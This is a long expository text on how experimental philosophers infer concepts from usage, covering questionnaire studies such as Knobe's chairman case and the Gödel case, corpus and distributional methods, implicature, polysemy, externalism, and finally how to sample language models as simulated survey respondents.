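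On a scale from 0 to 6, people in Knobe's study gave the agents an average of 4.8 for blame in the harmful stories and 1.4 for praise in the helpful ones, and those who gave more praise or blame tended to say that the side effect was intentional. This pattern is consistent both with blame distorting the judgment of intention and with people blaming the chairman because they think he acted intentionally. The German survey asked about blame first, so people could condemn the chairman before they judged his intention, and the gap was still 83 points. This is some evidence against the idea that they said yes merely because they had no other way to condemn him. Still, someone who has just given the chairman a 6 for blame may be more inclined to find fault with him again.

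On a mediation explanation, the concept is purely descriptive and people apply it correctly. Their answers differ because changing "help" to "harm" also changes some other fact that matters. For instance, readers may suppose that the chairman in the harm story had a reason to stop and overrode it, while the chairman in the help story had nothing to override. The two men would then have different states of mind, although they use nearly the same words. To test this, a researcher would ask readers what was going on in the chairman's mind, check whether their replies predict their answers about intention, and then write new stories in which that feature is the same in the help and harm versions. If the gap in answers disappears, the explanation gains strong support. If the gap remains, only that version of the explanation has failed, since another feature might be responsible.

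All three explanations predict a high figure for harm and a low one for help, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is close to 1. The figures are strong evidence against the combined claim that "intentionally" applies only to what an agent is trying to do and that people apply the word accurately. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman criticised Knobe's conclusions but accepted his finding about the word. In his reply, Knobe took their objection to be about whether the use of the word reveals the concept.

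Later studies found that moral considerations also affect whether people say that someone knew something, caused something, or is happy. Knobe objected that Hindriks's comparison with a guilty mind doesn't explain why moral judgment has such a wide influence. Chartrand notes that Knobe came to attribute the effect to a general influence of moral judgment on thought rather than to the concept of intentional action in particular. But a general bias towards blaming people would also explain much of this range of effects, so the range mainly counts against explanations that apply only to "intentionally".

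Schmidt-Petri and colleagues go further and conclude from the differences between groups that there is almost certainly no one true explanation of the effect. This seems premature, because if people differ in how bad they think it is to harm the environment, a single mechanism could produce a large gap in some groups and a smaller one in others.

### Counting words that nobody asked for

Corpus research avoids the artificial setting of a questionnaire. The Corpus of Contemporary American English, which philosophers often use, contains over a billion words from speech, fiction, magazines, newspapers and academic journals. A search for a word lists its occurrences, each with a little surrounding text. Bluhm argues in *Corpus Analysis in Philosophy* that text recorded independently of a research question is unbiased with respect to that question, whereas philosophers who invent their own examples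 may choose ones that suit their theory.

Bluhm gives the example of the phrase "disposed to". Some philosophers had appealed to its ordinary use when discussing the lasting tendencies of objects, such as a glass's tendency to break. Barbara Vetter examined the 226 relevant occurrences in the American corpus and found none that referred to a lasting tendency of an inanimate thing. She concluded that her opponents were relying on a technical term from their own theory.

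Counts of "know" are harder to interpret. The philosopher Jennifer Nagel noted on OUPblog that it is the sixth most common verb in spoken American English. She took this as a sign of how much people care about knowledge, though she granted that some of the count comes from fixed phrases such as "you know". Hansen, Porter and Francis (2019) measured this share in *A Corpus Study of "Know"*. In a random sample of 500 spoken uses, 254 were discourse markers, words that help to manage a conversation without adding to what the speaker asserts. Only eight of 500 uses from academic writing were discourse markers, all in quotations of speech. Without discourse markers, "know" ranks between eleventh and fourteenth among spoken verbs.

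A computer can count the word, but it has trouble telling its uses apart. A search for "know that" finds claims to know a fact, but people often leave out "that". In one sample of 100 uses of "know", 12 of the 27 claims of this kind included the word and 15 did not. A program that analyses grammar did better but still missed about 40 per cent. Hansen and colleagues therefore classified a random sample of 500 uses from the whole corpus by hand, and Sytsma and colleagues give the results:

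| Use of "know" | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse marker | "It was, you know, late" | 32.8% |
| Knowing that something is so | "I know that it's sunny" | 22.6% |
| Knowing who, when, how and so on | "I know who did it" | 20.2% |
| "Known as" and similar phrases | "a town now known as Oslo" | 10.4% |
| Knowing a person or thing | "I know her" | 7.4% |

Philosophers of knowledge have written mostly about knowing that something is so. This use accounts for less than a quarter of the sample, or about a third excluding discourse markers. The frequency of the word "know" is therefore a poor measure of how often people talk about knowledge. These figures do not show that philosophers have chosen the wrong concept, since a rare use may still matter a great deal.

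Other languages can also provide evidence of a distinction when English uses one word for both meanings. French uses "savoir" for knowing a fact and "connaître" for knowing a person, and German uses "wissen" and "kennen" in the same way. Hansen and colleagues take this as evidence that "know" has more than one meaning.

Comparing how people use two words can reveal more than counting uses of one. Shaun Nichols and Ángel Pinillos examined 802 statements that someone knows something, from recordings of speech by or around children. None had the form "I know, but I could be wrong", while many statements with "think" allowed for error. This difference is evidence that speakers distinguish knowing from thinking by whether they are willing to add that they might be mistaken. It is weaker evidence that knowledge requires certainty, since people may avoid saying "I know, but I could be wrong" only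 because it sounds odd.

Chartrand reviewed 43 corpus studies by philosophers and found that only 13 used a comparison to rule out other explanations. He makes a similar criticism of Hansen and colleagues, who tested Kent Bach's claim that when we say someone doesn't know something, we usually mean that the person lacks the information, not that the person's evidence is too weak. Most of the denials of knowledge in their sample fitted the claim, but Chartrand says they should also have looked at sentences that affirm knowledge, to find out whether the pattern is specific to denials. That comparison would be valuable, but counting denials is the right way to test the part of Bach's claim about what we usually mean.

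### The company that words keep

Researchers can also count the words that appear next to a given word. Ulatowski, Weijers and Sytsma report in *Corpus Methods in Philosophy* a search for the nouns that most often follow "caused the" and "responsible for the". Most were words for bad things, such as "death", "accident" and "crash". This result resembles the moral effects found in vignette studies, though no questionnaire prompted it, and it is open to the same two interpretations. The concept of a cause may be partly evaluative, or people may talk more about causes when something has gone wrong because they want an explanation. The researchers therefore also searched for other expressions that mean much the same as "cause". If words for bad outcomes follow those expressions just as often, the pattern probably comes from what people choose to talk about.

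Two words can be similar in meaning and hardly ever appear together. A writer who has used "doctor" in a sentence seldom needs "physician" as well. Distributional methods therefore compare the contexts in which each word appears. The simplest version represents a word as a vector, a list of numbers that record how often it occurs near certain other words. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

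cosine(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose that in some small corpus "doctor" occurs 40 times near "patient", 30 times near "call" and never near "pipe". Its vector is (40, 30, 0), with a length of 50. The rarer word "physician" has the vector (12, 5, 0), with a length of 13, and "plumber" has (0, 3, 4), with a length of 5. Then:

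cosine(doctor, physician) = (40 × 12 + 30 × 5 + 0 × 0) ÷ (50 × 13) = 630 ÷ 650, or about 0.97

cosine(doctor, plumber) = (40 × 0 + 30 × 3 + 0 × 4) ÷ (50 × 5) = 90 ÷ 250 = 0.36

Dividing by the lengths means that "doctor" does not count as different from "physician" just because people use it more often. Real systems use vectors with many more entries, and the program usually learns the numbers from the text. In one system built from the American corpus, the cosine for "doctor" and "physician" was 0.83, and "doctor" was the closest word to "physician". In a similar system, the phrases "caused the" and "responsible for the" were also extremely close.

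A high cosine shows that two words occur in similar contexts, but their meanings may still differ. "Hot" and "cold" are opposites, yet both occur near "weather", "water" and "coffee". A low cosine suggests a difference in use without showing what the difference is, so someone still has to read the sentences. Simple systems give each word only one vector, which mixes the two meanings of "bank". Newer methods, including those behind language models, represent a word differently in each context.

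Any method that starts from words may also miss a concept that people express in some other way. Ulatowski and colleagues report that outside academic texts "moral responsibility" occurs only 69 times in the American corpus, compared with 9,501 times for "responsibility". They contrast this with a philosopher's remark that one often hears moral responsibility mentioned in everyday speech. Colin Allen replied that speakers leave out "moral" when the context makes it obvious, so many of the other 9,432 uses could be about moral responsibility. Ulatowski and colleagues answered that he had misunderstood what the research was testing. His point still applies to anyone who uses the frequency of a phrase to measure how often people think about something.

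### Skateboards, bicycles and drones

Researchers have tried both methods on "vehicle", because lawyers have long argued about what a rule against vehicles in a park would forbid. Thomas Lee and Stephen Mouritsen read 100 randomly chosen uses of the word in a corpus of online news. In 91 of them it referred to a car or something similar, and in none to a bicycle, an aeroplane or a skateboard. When Kevin Tobia asked people directly, over 90 per cent said a car is a vehicle, about 75 per cent said an aeroplane is, and about 65 per cent said a bicycle is. A clear majority said a skateboard is not a vehicle, whereas 60 of the imaginary model's 100 answers were "yes".

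Tobia concluded that ordinary meaning goes beyond what a corpus records. Sytsma, in *Ordinary Meaning and Consilience of Evidence*, thinks surveys and corpus searches agree much more closely than Tobia's conclusion suggests. Americans mention cars about six times as often as bicycles, so "vehicle" would usually refer to a car even if it applied equally well to both. A sample of 100 is also too small to show that a use does not exist. Sytsma searched the American corpus, which draws on a wider range of sources than the news corpus, and found "his bicycle is his only vehicle" and several descriptions of aeroplanes as vehicles.

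Sytsma then went through the rest of Tobia's list, which had 24 items excluding the word "vehicle" itself. He found examples in the corpus for all 13 items that most people had accepted, and for only two of the 11 that most people had rejected, a canoe and a drone. People had been almost evenly split on the canoe, but over 80 per cent had said that a drone is not a vehicle. Sytsma suggests that drones appear in the corpus mainly as military "unmanned aerial vehicles", while people who had just answered questions about pogo sticks and toy cars may have been thinking of a toy.

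The agreement is impressive, but the test was not very strict. Sytsma already knew the survey results when he searched, and he accepted a racing wheelchair in place of the electric one on Tobia's list. Also, a single example shows only that somebody once used the word that way.

In a survey, the researcher chooses the cases, including rare ones, and can change one detail at a time. Respondents can also say that a pogo stick is not a vehicle, which hardly anyone writes down otherwise. But a questionnaire is an unusual setting, and people know that someone is studying them, which can influence their answers. A corpus avoids that influence, but it is limited to what people happened to write about, which is biased towards common and newsworthy things. It will rarely contain enough examples of a very specific situation, such as a chairman who harms the environment and doesn't care.

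The two methods may also pick out different parts of a concept. Tobia asked another group to rate how far each thing was a prototypical vehicle and how far it was technically a vehicle. Only cars, buses and trucks, which writers usually mean by the word, scored well above the midpoint as prototypes. Nearly everything except the toy car scored above the midpoint as technically a vehicle, including bicycles and aeroplanes, which writers only occasionally call vehicles. A researcher who looked only at the most common uses could easily mistake the prototype for the whole concept.

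### Why a second method can be worth more than a larger sample

Surveying more people reduces chance error but not systematic error. If half of a population would say yes to a question, a random sample of 100 will usually come within about 10 percentage points of the true figure, and a sample of 10,000 within about 1 point. But if the wording leads an extra 15 per cent of people to say yes, the larger survey will give a precise estimate that is about 15 points too high.

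The chairman study shows the same thing. If Knobe's two groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on his 59-point gap was about 18 points either way. In the German study, with 29 times as many people, it was a little over 2 points. The larger study left hardly any doubt that the effect exists and showed that it extends well beyond one park. But it used essentially the same story and the same question, so its results could not show whether the effect comes from an evaluative concept, a distorted judgment or a difference in the chairman's state of mind.

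Likelihood ratios make the advantage of a second method clearer. Suppose one hypothesis is that English speakers really do count bicycles as vehicles, and the rival is that Tobia's questionnaire led them to say so. Both predict a majority of yeses, so the ratio is about 1, and it stays there if he asks ten thousand more people the same question. Now someone searches a corpus for writers who call a bicycle a vehicle. If the chance of finding some is 0.9 on the first hypothesis and 0.3 on the second, finding them gives a ratio of 3. Someone who started out undecided should now be 75 per cent confident in the first hypothesis. (The probabilities are invented, but the questionnaire cannot have influenced what people had already written.)

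This works only if the two methods are unlikely to go wrong in the same way. Leading questions can bias a survey but not a corpus, yet both methods record how people use words. If people say "intentionally" whenever they are angry with someone, that mistake will appear in newspapers as well as in questionnaires. Agreement between the two would then not help show which of the three explanations is right, and a small experiment that varied anger while keeping the harm the same would be more useful than a much larger corpus.

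## When does usage mislead about the concept behind it?

A questionnaire and a text collection can agree and still misrepresent a concept, because people have many reasons for using or avoiding a word besides whether it applies. They hold back true sentences that would mislead, use one word for two things, and repeat terms that only a doctor or a chemist could explain. Any of these habits can make people seem to draw a conceptual distinction that they don't, or hide one that they do.

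### True things that nobody says

Someone looking at a ripe tomato in good light would not normally say "It looks red to me". Paul Grice's explanation was that people expect each other to say as much as is useful, and "It looks red to me" is a weaker claim than "It's red". A speaker who chooses the weaker sentence therefore suggests that she has a reason to avoid the stronger one. Grice called this kind of suggestion a conversational implicature, meaning something a speaker conveys by using a sentence even though the sentence itself does not mean it. On this account, the weaker sentence is still true of the tomato, and it would be a mistake to conclude from usage that a thing only looks red to someone when there is some doubt about whether it is red.

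He also proposed a test, which is to cancel the suggestion and see whether the result makes sense. "It looks red to me, and I don't mean that there is any doubt about it" is long-winded but consistent, whereas "He is a bachelor, and I don't mean that he is unmarried" is a contradiction. The test counts against Ryle's claim about "voluntary", since "She made the gift voluntarily, and there was nothing wrong with it" makes sense. But it cannot show that a word has only one meaning. "I'm going to the bank, and I don't mean the one with the money" also makes sense, because the second half clarifies which kind of bank the speaker means.

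Implicature can affect survey answers too. Sytsma and colleagues describe an experiment by Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe about a machine that short-circuits only if a black wire and a red wire both touch the battery. The black wire is meant to touch it and the red wire is not, but one day both do. On a scale from 1 to 7, people's average agreement that the red wire's contact caused the short circuit was 4.9, compared with 2.7 for the black wire. The concept of a cause may be partly about what ought to happen, but some researchers suspect that the materials or the setting produced the difference. For example, people may take the question to be about what went wrong, and reject the statement about the black wire because it would mislead someone trying to repair the machine.

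A survey can deal with this by cancelling the implicature in the statement itself, such as "The black wire was one of the causes, though it was where it should have been." If people accept that as readily as the matching statement about the red wire, implicature is the better explanation. A corpus doesn't allow this test, because nobody can go back and ask the writers about sentences they left out.

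### One word for two things

A word with two senses can make one concept look confused or two concepts look like one. Linguists test for two senses by using the word once in a sentence that requires both. "The bank was steep and closed at five" sounds like a joke, which is good evidence that "bank" has two senses. The test is less reliable when the senses are close. "The book is heavy and badly argued" sounds fine, although "heavy" describes the physical object and "badly argued" describes the text.

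Closely related senses of a word can mislead even people who know about them. *How understanding shapes reasoning* (Fischer and Herbelot, 2022) examines an argument by the philosopher A. J. Ayer about Macbeth, who hallucinates a dagger. Ayer distinguished two senses of "see". In the ordinary sense, Macbeth saw no dagger because there wasn't one, but in the other he did, because that is a natural way to describe his experience. Ayer then reasoned that if Macbeth saw anything, it must have been something only he had access to, a "sense-datum". Other steps in the argument extend this conclusion to all seeing.

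Fischer and Herbelot think the argument shifts from one sense of "see" to the other. Macbeth saw something only in the sense that describes his experience, but only the ordinary sense requires that what a person sees is there. To explain how a careful writer could miss this just after drawing the distinction himself, they cite research on how people process words. A word calls up typical information within about a quarter of a second, largely regardless of context. For "see", this includes the information that the thing is there and that the viewer knows it is. The more often people have met a word in one sense, the more strongly it calls up that sense's features. Readers can and usually do suppress what doesn't fit, so Fischer and Herbelot accept that they need experiments to show that this particular mistake occurs.

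If they are right, a questionnaire that carefully explains a special sense of a word may still collect answers about the common one. A researcher can check by asking a follow-up question whose answer differs between the two senses, such as whether anyone else in the room could have picked up what Macbeth saw.

### A concept without a word

German has a word, "übermorgen", for the day after tomorrow. Modern English has no everyday word for it, but English speakers still make appointments for that day. Languages tend to have short words for what people often need to mention, and speakers use phrases, gestures or grammar for the rest. A researcher who searches only for a word will miss a concept that people express in these other ways.

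In 1968, Brent Berlin and two colleagues reported that speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language of southern Mexico, had no general word for plants but still treated them as a group. Speakers used one counting word for plants and another for animals.

Where grammar gives no such clue, a researcher can ask people to sort objects without naming them, or teach them an invented word with three or four examples and see which new things they apply it to. If they all extend the word in the same way, they probably share a concept that fits it. But they may have formed that concept during the test, so the researcher also needs signs that they already treated the things alike, such as having assumed that what harms one of the things will harm the others.

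### Words that depend on experts and surroundings

Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech. For any particular tree, he would have answered "Is this an elm?" and "Is this a beech?" the same way. Yet his word "elm" still referred to elms, because he relied on people who could tell the two apart. Most speakers depend on experts in this way for many words.

Putnam argued that what a word refers to also depends on the speaker's surroundings. He imagined a planet just like Earth except that its rivers and lakes contain a different liquid, which he called XYZ. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemical composition of water, people on the two planets would have answered every question about "water" in the same way. Putnam held that they were still talking about different liquids, and therefore that even complete agreement in usage does not settle what a word refers to.

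Tyler Burge applied a similar argument to concepts. He imagined the man who believes he has arthritis in his thigh living in a different community, with the same body and the same history, where doctors use "arthritis" for such pains as well. There the man's complaint would be true. Burge concluded that the man would also have a different concept, although nothing in the man himself had changed. Jackman notes that some philosophers have taken views like these as a reason to distrust people's intuitions about reference in general.

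One can test whether speakers defer to experts by telling them what the experts have discovered. Speakers who defer will say that they were wrong, rather than that they meant something else. Hansen (2015), in *Experimental Philosophy of Language*, reviews several experiments of this kind. Jussi Jylkkä and colleagues told people about two substances that were alike on the surface and that experts believed had the same deep structure. Participants tended to say that the two were the same substance, and then learned that the experts had been mistaken. When asked whether it had been correct to call the substances the same, 48 per cent said no, 22 per cent said yes, 17 per cent said "on the one hand yes, on the other hand no", and 12 per cent could not say. Jylkkä and colleagues took this as support for a view like Putnam's because "no" was the most common answer. Hansen objects that too many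 of the other answers conflict with that view.

Some people even seem to contradict themselves. Nick Braisby and colleagues used another of Putnam's stories, in which cats turn out to be robots controlled from Mars. In one experiment 31 per cent of participants, and in another 15 per cent, gave the same verdict on "Tibby is a cat, though we were wrong about her being a mammal" and "Tibby is not a cat, though she is a robot controlled from Mars". Braisby and colleagues suggest that "cat" has two readings, one for things that fit our description of cats and one for whatever we have been calling cats, and that people switch between them.

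James Genone and Tania Lombrozo separated the two factors by inventing a disease, "tyleritis". Participants judged whether two speakers who used the word were thinking of the same disease. The speakers' descriptions of it either matched or differed, and their use of the word came from either the same source or different ones. The table shows the share of participants who said it was the same disease.

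| | Same source | Different source |
|---|---|---|
| Same description | 98% | 53% |
| Different description | 44% | 2% |

Most people probably take both descriptions and sources into account. If the two middling figures had come from two groups, one considering only descriptions and the other only sources, people who said yes to one mixed case should have said no to the other. Genone and Lombrozo found no such pattern.

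It can be hard to tell from usage whether a word has a second sense or a sentence using it only carries an implicature. Shaun Nichols and colleagues told people about the catoblepas, a mythical creature that researchers trace to encounters with wildebeests. People agreed more with "'Catoblepas' refers to wildebeests" than with "Catoblepas exist", which is odd if the first sentence is literally true. Nichols and colleagues infer that the word can refer in two ways. But Hansen reports that a reader might take the first sentence to convey only that the legend began with wildebeests.

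People's answers are still useful when they defer to others about what a word means, because their readiness to withdraw an answer is part of how they use the word, and a longer interview can reveal it. But no interview in 1750 could have revealed that water is H₂O.

### Different concepts or different beliefs?

Two people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may have different concepts of a planet, or they may only have different beliefs about Pluto. If they still disagree once they have the same facts about its size, orbit and neighbours, they probably have different concepts.

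In 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine questioned whether anyone can draw this distinction in a principled way. Philosophers had separated statements that are true because of what their words mean from statements that are true because of how the world is. Quine argued that their definitions of the first group relied on notions such as sameness of meaning, which needed explaining just as much. He also held that people could give up any statement if they changed enough of their other beliefs. Putnam later gave an example from physics. Before Einstein, "kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the velocity" looked like a definition, yet physicists gave it up and still thought they were talking about the same quantity. It is hard to say whether they acquired a new concept or new beliefs about the same thing. The same doubt applies to Pluto, because two people who agree about its size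 and orbit may still have different beliefs about which properties matter in astronomy.

Grice and P. F. Strawson gave what I think most readers will find an intuitive reply in 1956.

We wouldn't believe a neighbour who said that his three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types, an advanced piece of logic, but we know what would convince us. If he said that the child was an adult, we wouldn't know what he was claiming. People largely agree on which of these two cases a new sentence resembles, so something about their use of words must guide them. A survey could measure this agreement by asking people whether the speaker of each sentence is mistaken or whether they would have to ask what he means.

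This does not restore a sharp line, and Quine could say that the second claim is just much harder to accept than the first. But a difference of degree is enough for most research. A disagreement that continues after the researcher has supplied every relevant fact they can is better evidence of different concepts than one that ends after the first fact.

### The same question in two frames

People also make mistakes, and their answers can depend on how a researcher presents a case. Sytsma and colleagues describe a study in which Nichols and Knobe told 41 people about a universe where determinism is true. When asked whether a person in that universe can be fully morally responsible for their actions, 86 per cent of one group said no. The other group read about Bill, who lives there and burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary. Only 28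 per cent of that group denied that Bill was fully morally responsible.

These answers conflict, because if nobody in that universe can be fully responsible, Bill can't be. Because Nichols and Knobe assigned people to the groups at random, one can combine the two figures. If 86 per cent of people would give the first answer and 72 per cent would hold Bill responsible, at least 58 per cent would do both. (With about 20 people in each group, that figure is only rough.)

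The percentages do not show which answer is the mistake. Horror at Bill's crime may have distorted people's judgment, or the abstract question may have prompted a theory that they don't use when they judge a particular person. To find out, a researcher could tell a less upsetting story about the same universe, or show people both questions and see which answer they withdraw. The abstract question is not necessarily the purer measure. *Nobody would really talk that way!* (Hansen, 2018) argues that philosophically important words can work differently in thought experiments and in ordinary life, and that researchers who use only abstract scenarios may misread their results.

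Findings like this support the restrictionist challenge. The argument is that some judgments about cases vary with culture or presentation, and nobody can reliably tell in advance which ones will, so philosophers should be slower to use their own as evidence. Joanna Demaree-Cotton has replied that the effects on moral judgments, at least, may be too small to support it.

### Who is John talking about?

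The Gödel study shows how much can depend on one ambiguous question. Its story comes from Saul Kripke, who used it to argue against descriptivism, the theory that a name refers to whoever best fits the description speakers associate with it. In the story, John knows Gödel only as the man who proved a certain theorem, but Schmidt actually proved it. Descriptivism therefore implies that John's "Gödel" refers to Schmidt. Kripke thought this was plainly wrong. On his causal-historical view, the name refers to the man who originally received it, because a chain of speakers connects John's use to him.

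Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2004), in *Semantics, cross-cultural style*, doubted that everyone shares Kripke's reaction. On their reading of earlier psychological research, East Asians rely more on similarity when they classify things and Westerners more on causes, so they predicted that Westerners would give the causal-historical answer more often. Each student read two Gödel-type stories, one of them about the Chinese astronomer Tsu Ch'ung Chih, and scored a point for each causal-historical answer. The Western students averaged 1.13 points out of 2 and the Hong Kong students 0.63. The students also read two stories modelled on Kripke's discussion of Jonah, in which nobody fits the description. On these, the Western students averaged 1.23 and the Hong Kong students 1.32, which was not a significant difference, so the prediction was confirmed only for the Gödel-type stories.

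The question was whom John "is talking about" when he uses the name. Machery and colleagues acknowledged that the two groups might have interpreted this question differently. Max Deutsch pointed out that it could mean either whom John intends to refer to or whom the name refers to. In a later study, Machery and others told participants to answer "regardless of who he might intend to be talking about", and Chinese and American participants still differed.

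Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood noticed another ambiguity. John believes that Gödel proved the theorem, but the narrator knows that Gödel stole it, and the question leaves unclear whose information to use. Hansen reports that 39.4 per cent of participants gave the causal-historical answer to the original question. The figure fell to 22 per cent when the wording emphasised John's point of view and rose to 57.4 per cent when it emphasised the narrator's. A still clearer version of the narrator's question raised it to 73.8 per cent. Changes in wording moved the figure by about 52 percentage points, twice the original gap between the cultures.

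Ambiguity therefore explains much of the variation, but apparently not all of it, because the difference between cultures reappeared with the clearest wording. Direct replications of the original study have had mixed results.

A clear question may still fail to measure how names refer. The Gödel story says that Gödel stole the proof, so participants who choose the thief, which is the causal-historical answer, may simply be repeating the narrator. Toorman and Haukioja, in *Semantics, Cross-Category Style*, tested this by replacing the names with words for tools and games. One story is about the "magnometer", which people believe measures magnetic fields but really measures the spectrum of light. Toorman and Haukioja assume that a tool's intended function determines what its name applies to, so the causal-historical answer should be rare if the test works. In their larger experiment, with 1,193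 British recruits, 74 per cent gave that answer to the original Gödel story and 49 per cent still gave it to the tool version.

The 49 per cent is good evidence that many such answers have nothing special to do with names, though the 25-point gap suggests that some do. The argument also depends on the assumption about tools, which is questionable because people might reasonably keep calling the instrument a magnometer after learning what it measures.

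### Objections to asking people at all

Michael Devitt agrees that philosophers have relied too much on their own intuitions, but he thinks surveys of other people's intuitions are the wrong remedy. He borrows a phrase from the philosopher Genoveva Martí to say that such surveys only "move in more armchairs". In *Whither Experimental Semantics?* (2012), Devitt argues that experiments should mainly test how people use names, for instance by getting them to produce sentences. Martí had similarly objected that the Gödel question elicits opinions about how names refer and so provides no evidence of how people use them.

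Machery and two colleagues replied with a study in which some participants judged whether a character's statement about Tsu Ch'ung Chih was true, while others answered the usual question, and the results were the same. Hansen observes that judging whether a claim is true is still a judgment about language, so the reply does not fully answer the objection. But he also thinks Martí goes too far, because the ability people use in conversation also helps shape their opinions about language.

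Devitt and Porot (2018), in *The Reference of Proper Names*, ran the kind of test Devitt had proposed and reported that the usage they elicited counts decisively against classical descriptivist theories. Their test is more direct than the Gödel question, and the result suggests that the original figures overstate how far people's use of names follows descriptions.

Devitt also holds that when intuitions do count, those of experts count for more, just as a zoologist's opinion about whether an animal is an echidna is worth more than a passer-by's. Machery tested this with the Tsu Ch'ung Chih story and found that 86.4 per cent of philosophers of language and semanticists gave the causal-historical answer, compared with 68.7 per cent of linguists who study discourse, language history or language in society, and 76.9 per cent of people with doctorates in other fields. The two kinds of language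 expert thus differed from the rest in opposite directions. Hansen cautions in a survey that the question was not fully clear and the experts may have read it differently. Sytsma and colleagues describe a more general problem, which is that people usually become experts by finding out when they are wrong, and thought experiments provide no such independent feedback.

Antti Kauppinen's objection is closer to Austin's complaint about Tennessen's respondents. Kauppinen argued in 2007 that when philosophers claim "we" would say something, they mean that competent speakers would say it after adequate reflection, if nothing but the meaning of the words influenced them. A quick answer on a questionnaire doesn't show what people would say under those conditions, so a philosopher has to talk with them, question them and let them reconsider.

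A first answer may be careless, so researchers can check that people understood the story and let them revise their answers. But reflection does not guarantee agreement. Professional philosophers have thought about these cases far longer than most people, and surveys still find notable disagreement among them. Irrelevant features of presentation also affect their judgments. A philosopher who says that those who disagree have not reflected well enough needs some evidence of poor reflection other than the disagreement.

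### When the inference is sound

Austin's two donkey stories nearly meet the conditions under which a researcher can rely on Goldman's assumption that people who have a concept are disposed to apply it correctly. The stories supply the relevant facts, so readers don't need to fill them in from their own beliefs. No specialist decides what "by mistake" means. The question has one natural reading, and a reader can consider both stories together before answering.

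A researcher would still want to replace the donkeys with something else, reword the question, and ask people whether the phrase they rejected would be false or merely misleading. A task that doesn't mention the phrases would also help, such as asking what the man should do differently next time. In one story he should check which donkey he is aiming at, and in the other he should wait until the animals stand still. If people still separate the cases in all these tests, a conceptual distinction predicts the results much better than implicature, framing or a misunderstanding does.

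Concluding that people lack a concept or distinction requires more evidence than concluding that they have one. They may have the concept but no word for it, or have a word they avoid using, and a test can easily miss a distinction they make.

Even a sound inference from usage may cover only part of what a concept does. *Experimental philosophy of science* criticises a study in which psychologists and neuroscientists gave hesitant answers about whether brain activity "represents" something. The study concluded that their concept of representation was imprecise and that brain science should reform or abandon it. But scientists also use concepts to direct attention, frame questions and borrow methods from other fields. For example, researchers who study disinformation have taken models from virology. They would presumably say that a false rumour is not a virus, but that answer would reveal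 nothing about how the concept of a virus has shaped their work.

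## How is a model sampled, and how much evidence is in a thousand answers?

Knobe questioned 78 strangers in a park. A language model can answer the same question a thousand times in a few minutes, at little cost, and a researcher can change the wording whenever she likes. How much evidence these answers provide depends on how she collected them and what she wants to generalise to, so she can't assume they are equivalent to a survey of a thousand people.

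### Repeated answers and temperature

The simplest procedure is to repeat one question. The share of yeses then estimates the probability of "yes", which depends partly on a setting called temperature. The network gives each possible token a score, z, and the program turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ [exp(z₁ ÷ T) + exp(z₂ ÷ T) + …]

Here exp is the exponential function and T is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, the program uses the probabilities the network learned. Lower temperatures make the most likely token more likely, and higher ones make the probabilities more even.

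Suppose the only options are "yes" and "no", with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at a temperature of 1. Sampling at another temperature, T, raises both probabilities to the power 1 ÷ T and rescales them to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "yes" is 0.6² ÷ (0.6² + 0.4²), or about 0.69. It is about 0.55 at a temperature of 2 and about 0.98 at 0.1, and it approaches 1 as the temperature approaches 0. A researcher who reports that a model answered "yes" 98 per cent of the time therefore has to report the temperature too.

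Some researchers set the temperature to 0 because they think randomness makes a study hard to reproduce. Ong calls this a misconception, since researchers should want to measure the probabilities. At temperature 0, a model that gives "yes" only slightly more probability than any other answer produces the same output as one that almost always says "yes".

If the developer makes the token probabilities available, the researcher can read them instead of sampling. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) add up the probabilities of all the valid answers, call the total the validity rate, and divide each answer's probability by it. For example, a model might give "Yes" 0.45, "yes" 0.09, "No" 0.30 and "no" 0.06, with the remaining 0.10 going to other tokens. The validity rate is 0.90, and the adjusted probability of a yes is 0.54 ÷ 0.90 = 0.6.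 A low validity rate is a warning that the adjusted probability describes an answer the model rarely gives.

This shortcut is not always available. Many companies don't disclose the probabilities, and some models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The probability of the final "yes" then depends on that reasoning, so the researcher still has to sample many chains. A word's probability also doesn't necessarily measure the model's confidence. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, read the probability of "yes" directly but explicitly don't assume that it measures confidence.

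### Changing the question

Repeating a question doesn't show how the model would have answered a different wording. Purushothama and colleagues studied the effect of wording with 138 invented insurance disputes, 15 models and nine versions of each question. In one example, a contractor's insurance covers his "landscaping" work, and a child is hurt on a trampoline he installed in a garden. One version asks whether ordinary English speakers would think he is covered, "yes or no". Others reverse the order to "no or yes", ask whether he is *not* covered, ask whether the model agrees or disagrees with a statement, or offer two lettered options. The researchers found that such slight changes could lead to very different conclusions.

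A prompt variant should leave the content of the question unchanged, and these mostly do once the researcher reverses the scoring of the negative ones. But "Do you disagree that John is not covered?" is also hard for people. A model that gets it wrong may just have trouble with the double negative, so the error would be weak evidence about how it handles "landscaping". Reversing the order of the options is a cleaner test because it adds no difficulty.

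Researchers can also vary the prompt by assigning the model a persona. Aher and colleagues gave each simulated participant a title and a surname. In one prompt, Ms. Olson has to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and the text breaks off just before her verdict for the model to complete. Changing the name produces a new participant. In a bargaining game, decisions varied consistently with the simulated participants' gender. But every participant comes from the same weights, so a quirk of the model can affect them all. When Aher and colleagues asked for the melting point of aluminium, most of the participants simulated by the newer models gave exactly the right figure.

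A researcher can avoid the word "vehicle" by asking about similarity. The model rates how alike two things are, such as a skateboard and a bicycle, or picks the odd one out of three. A program then places all the items on a map, with similar ones close together. Rating every pair of the 24 items on Tobia's list means rating 276 pairs. If cars, bicycles and aeroplanes end up in one region and bookshelves in another, the model separates them even when no question mentions vehicles. But a skateboard resembles a surfboard in shape and a bicycle in use, so the map may change with how the model interprets the question.

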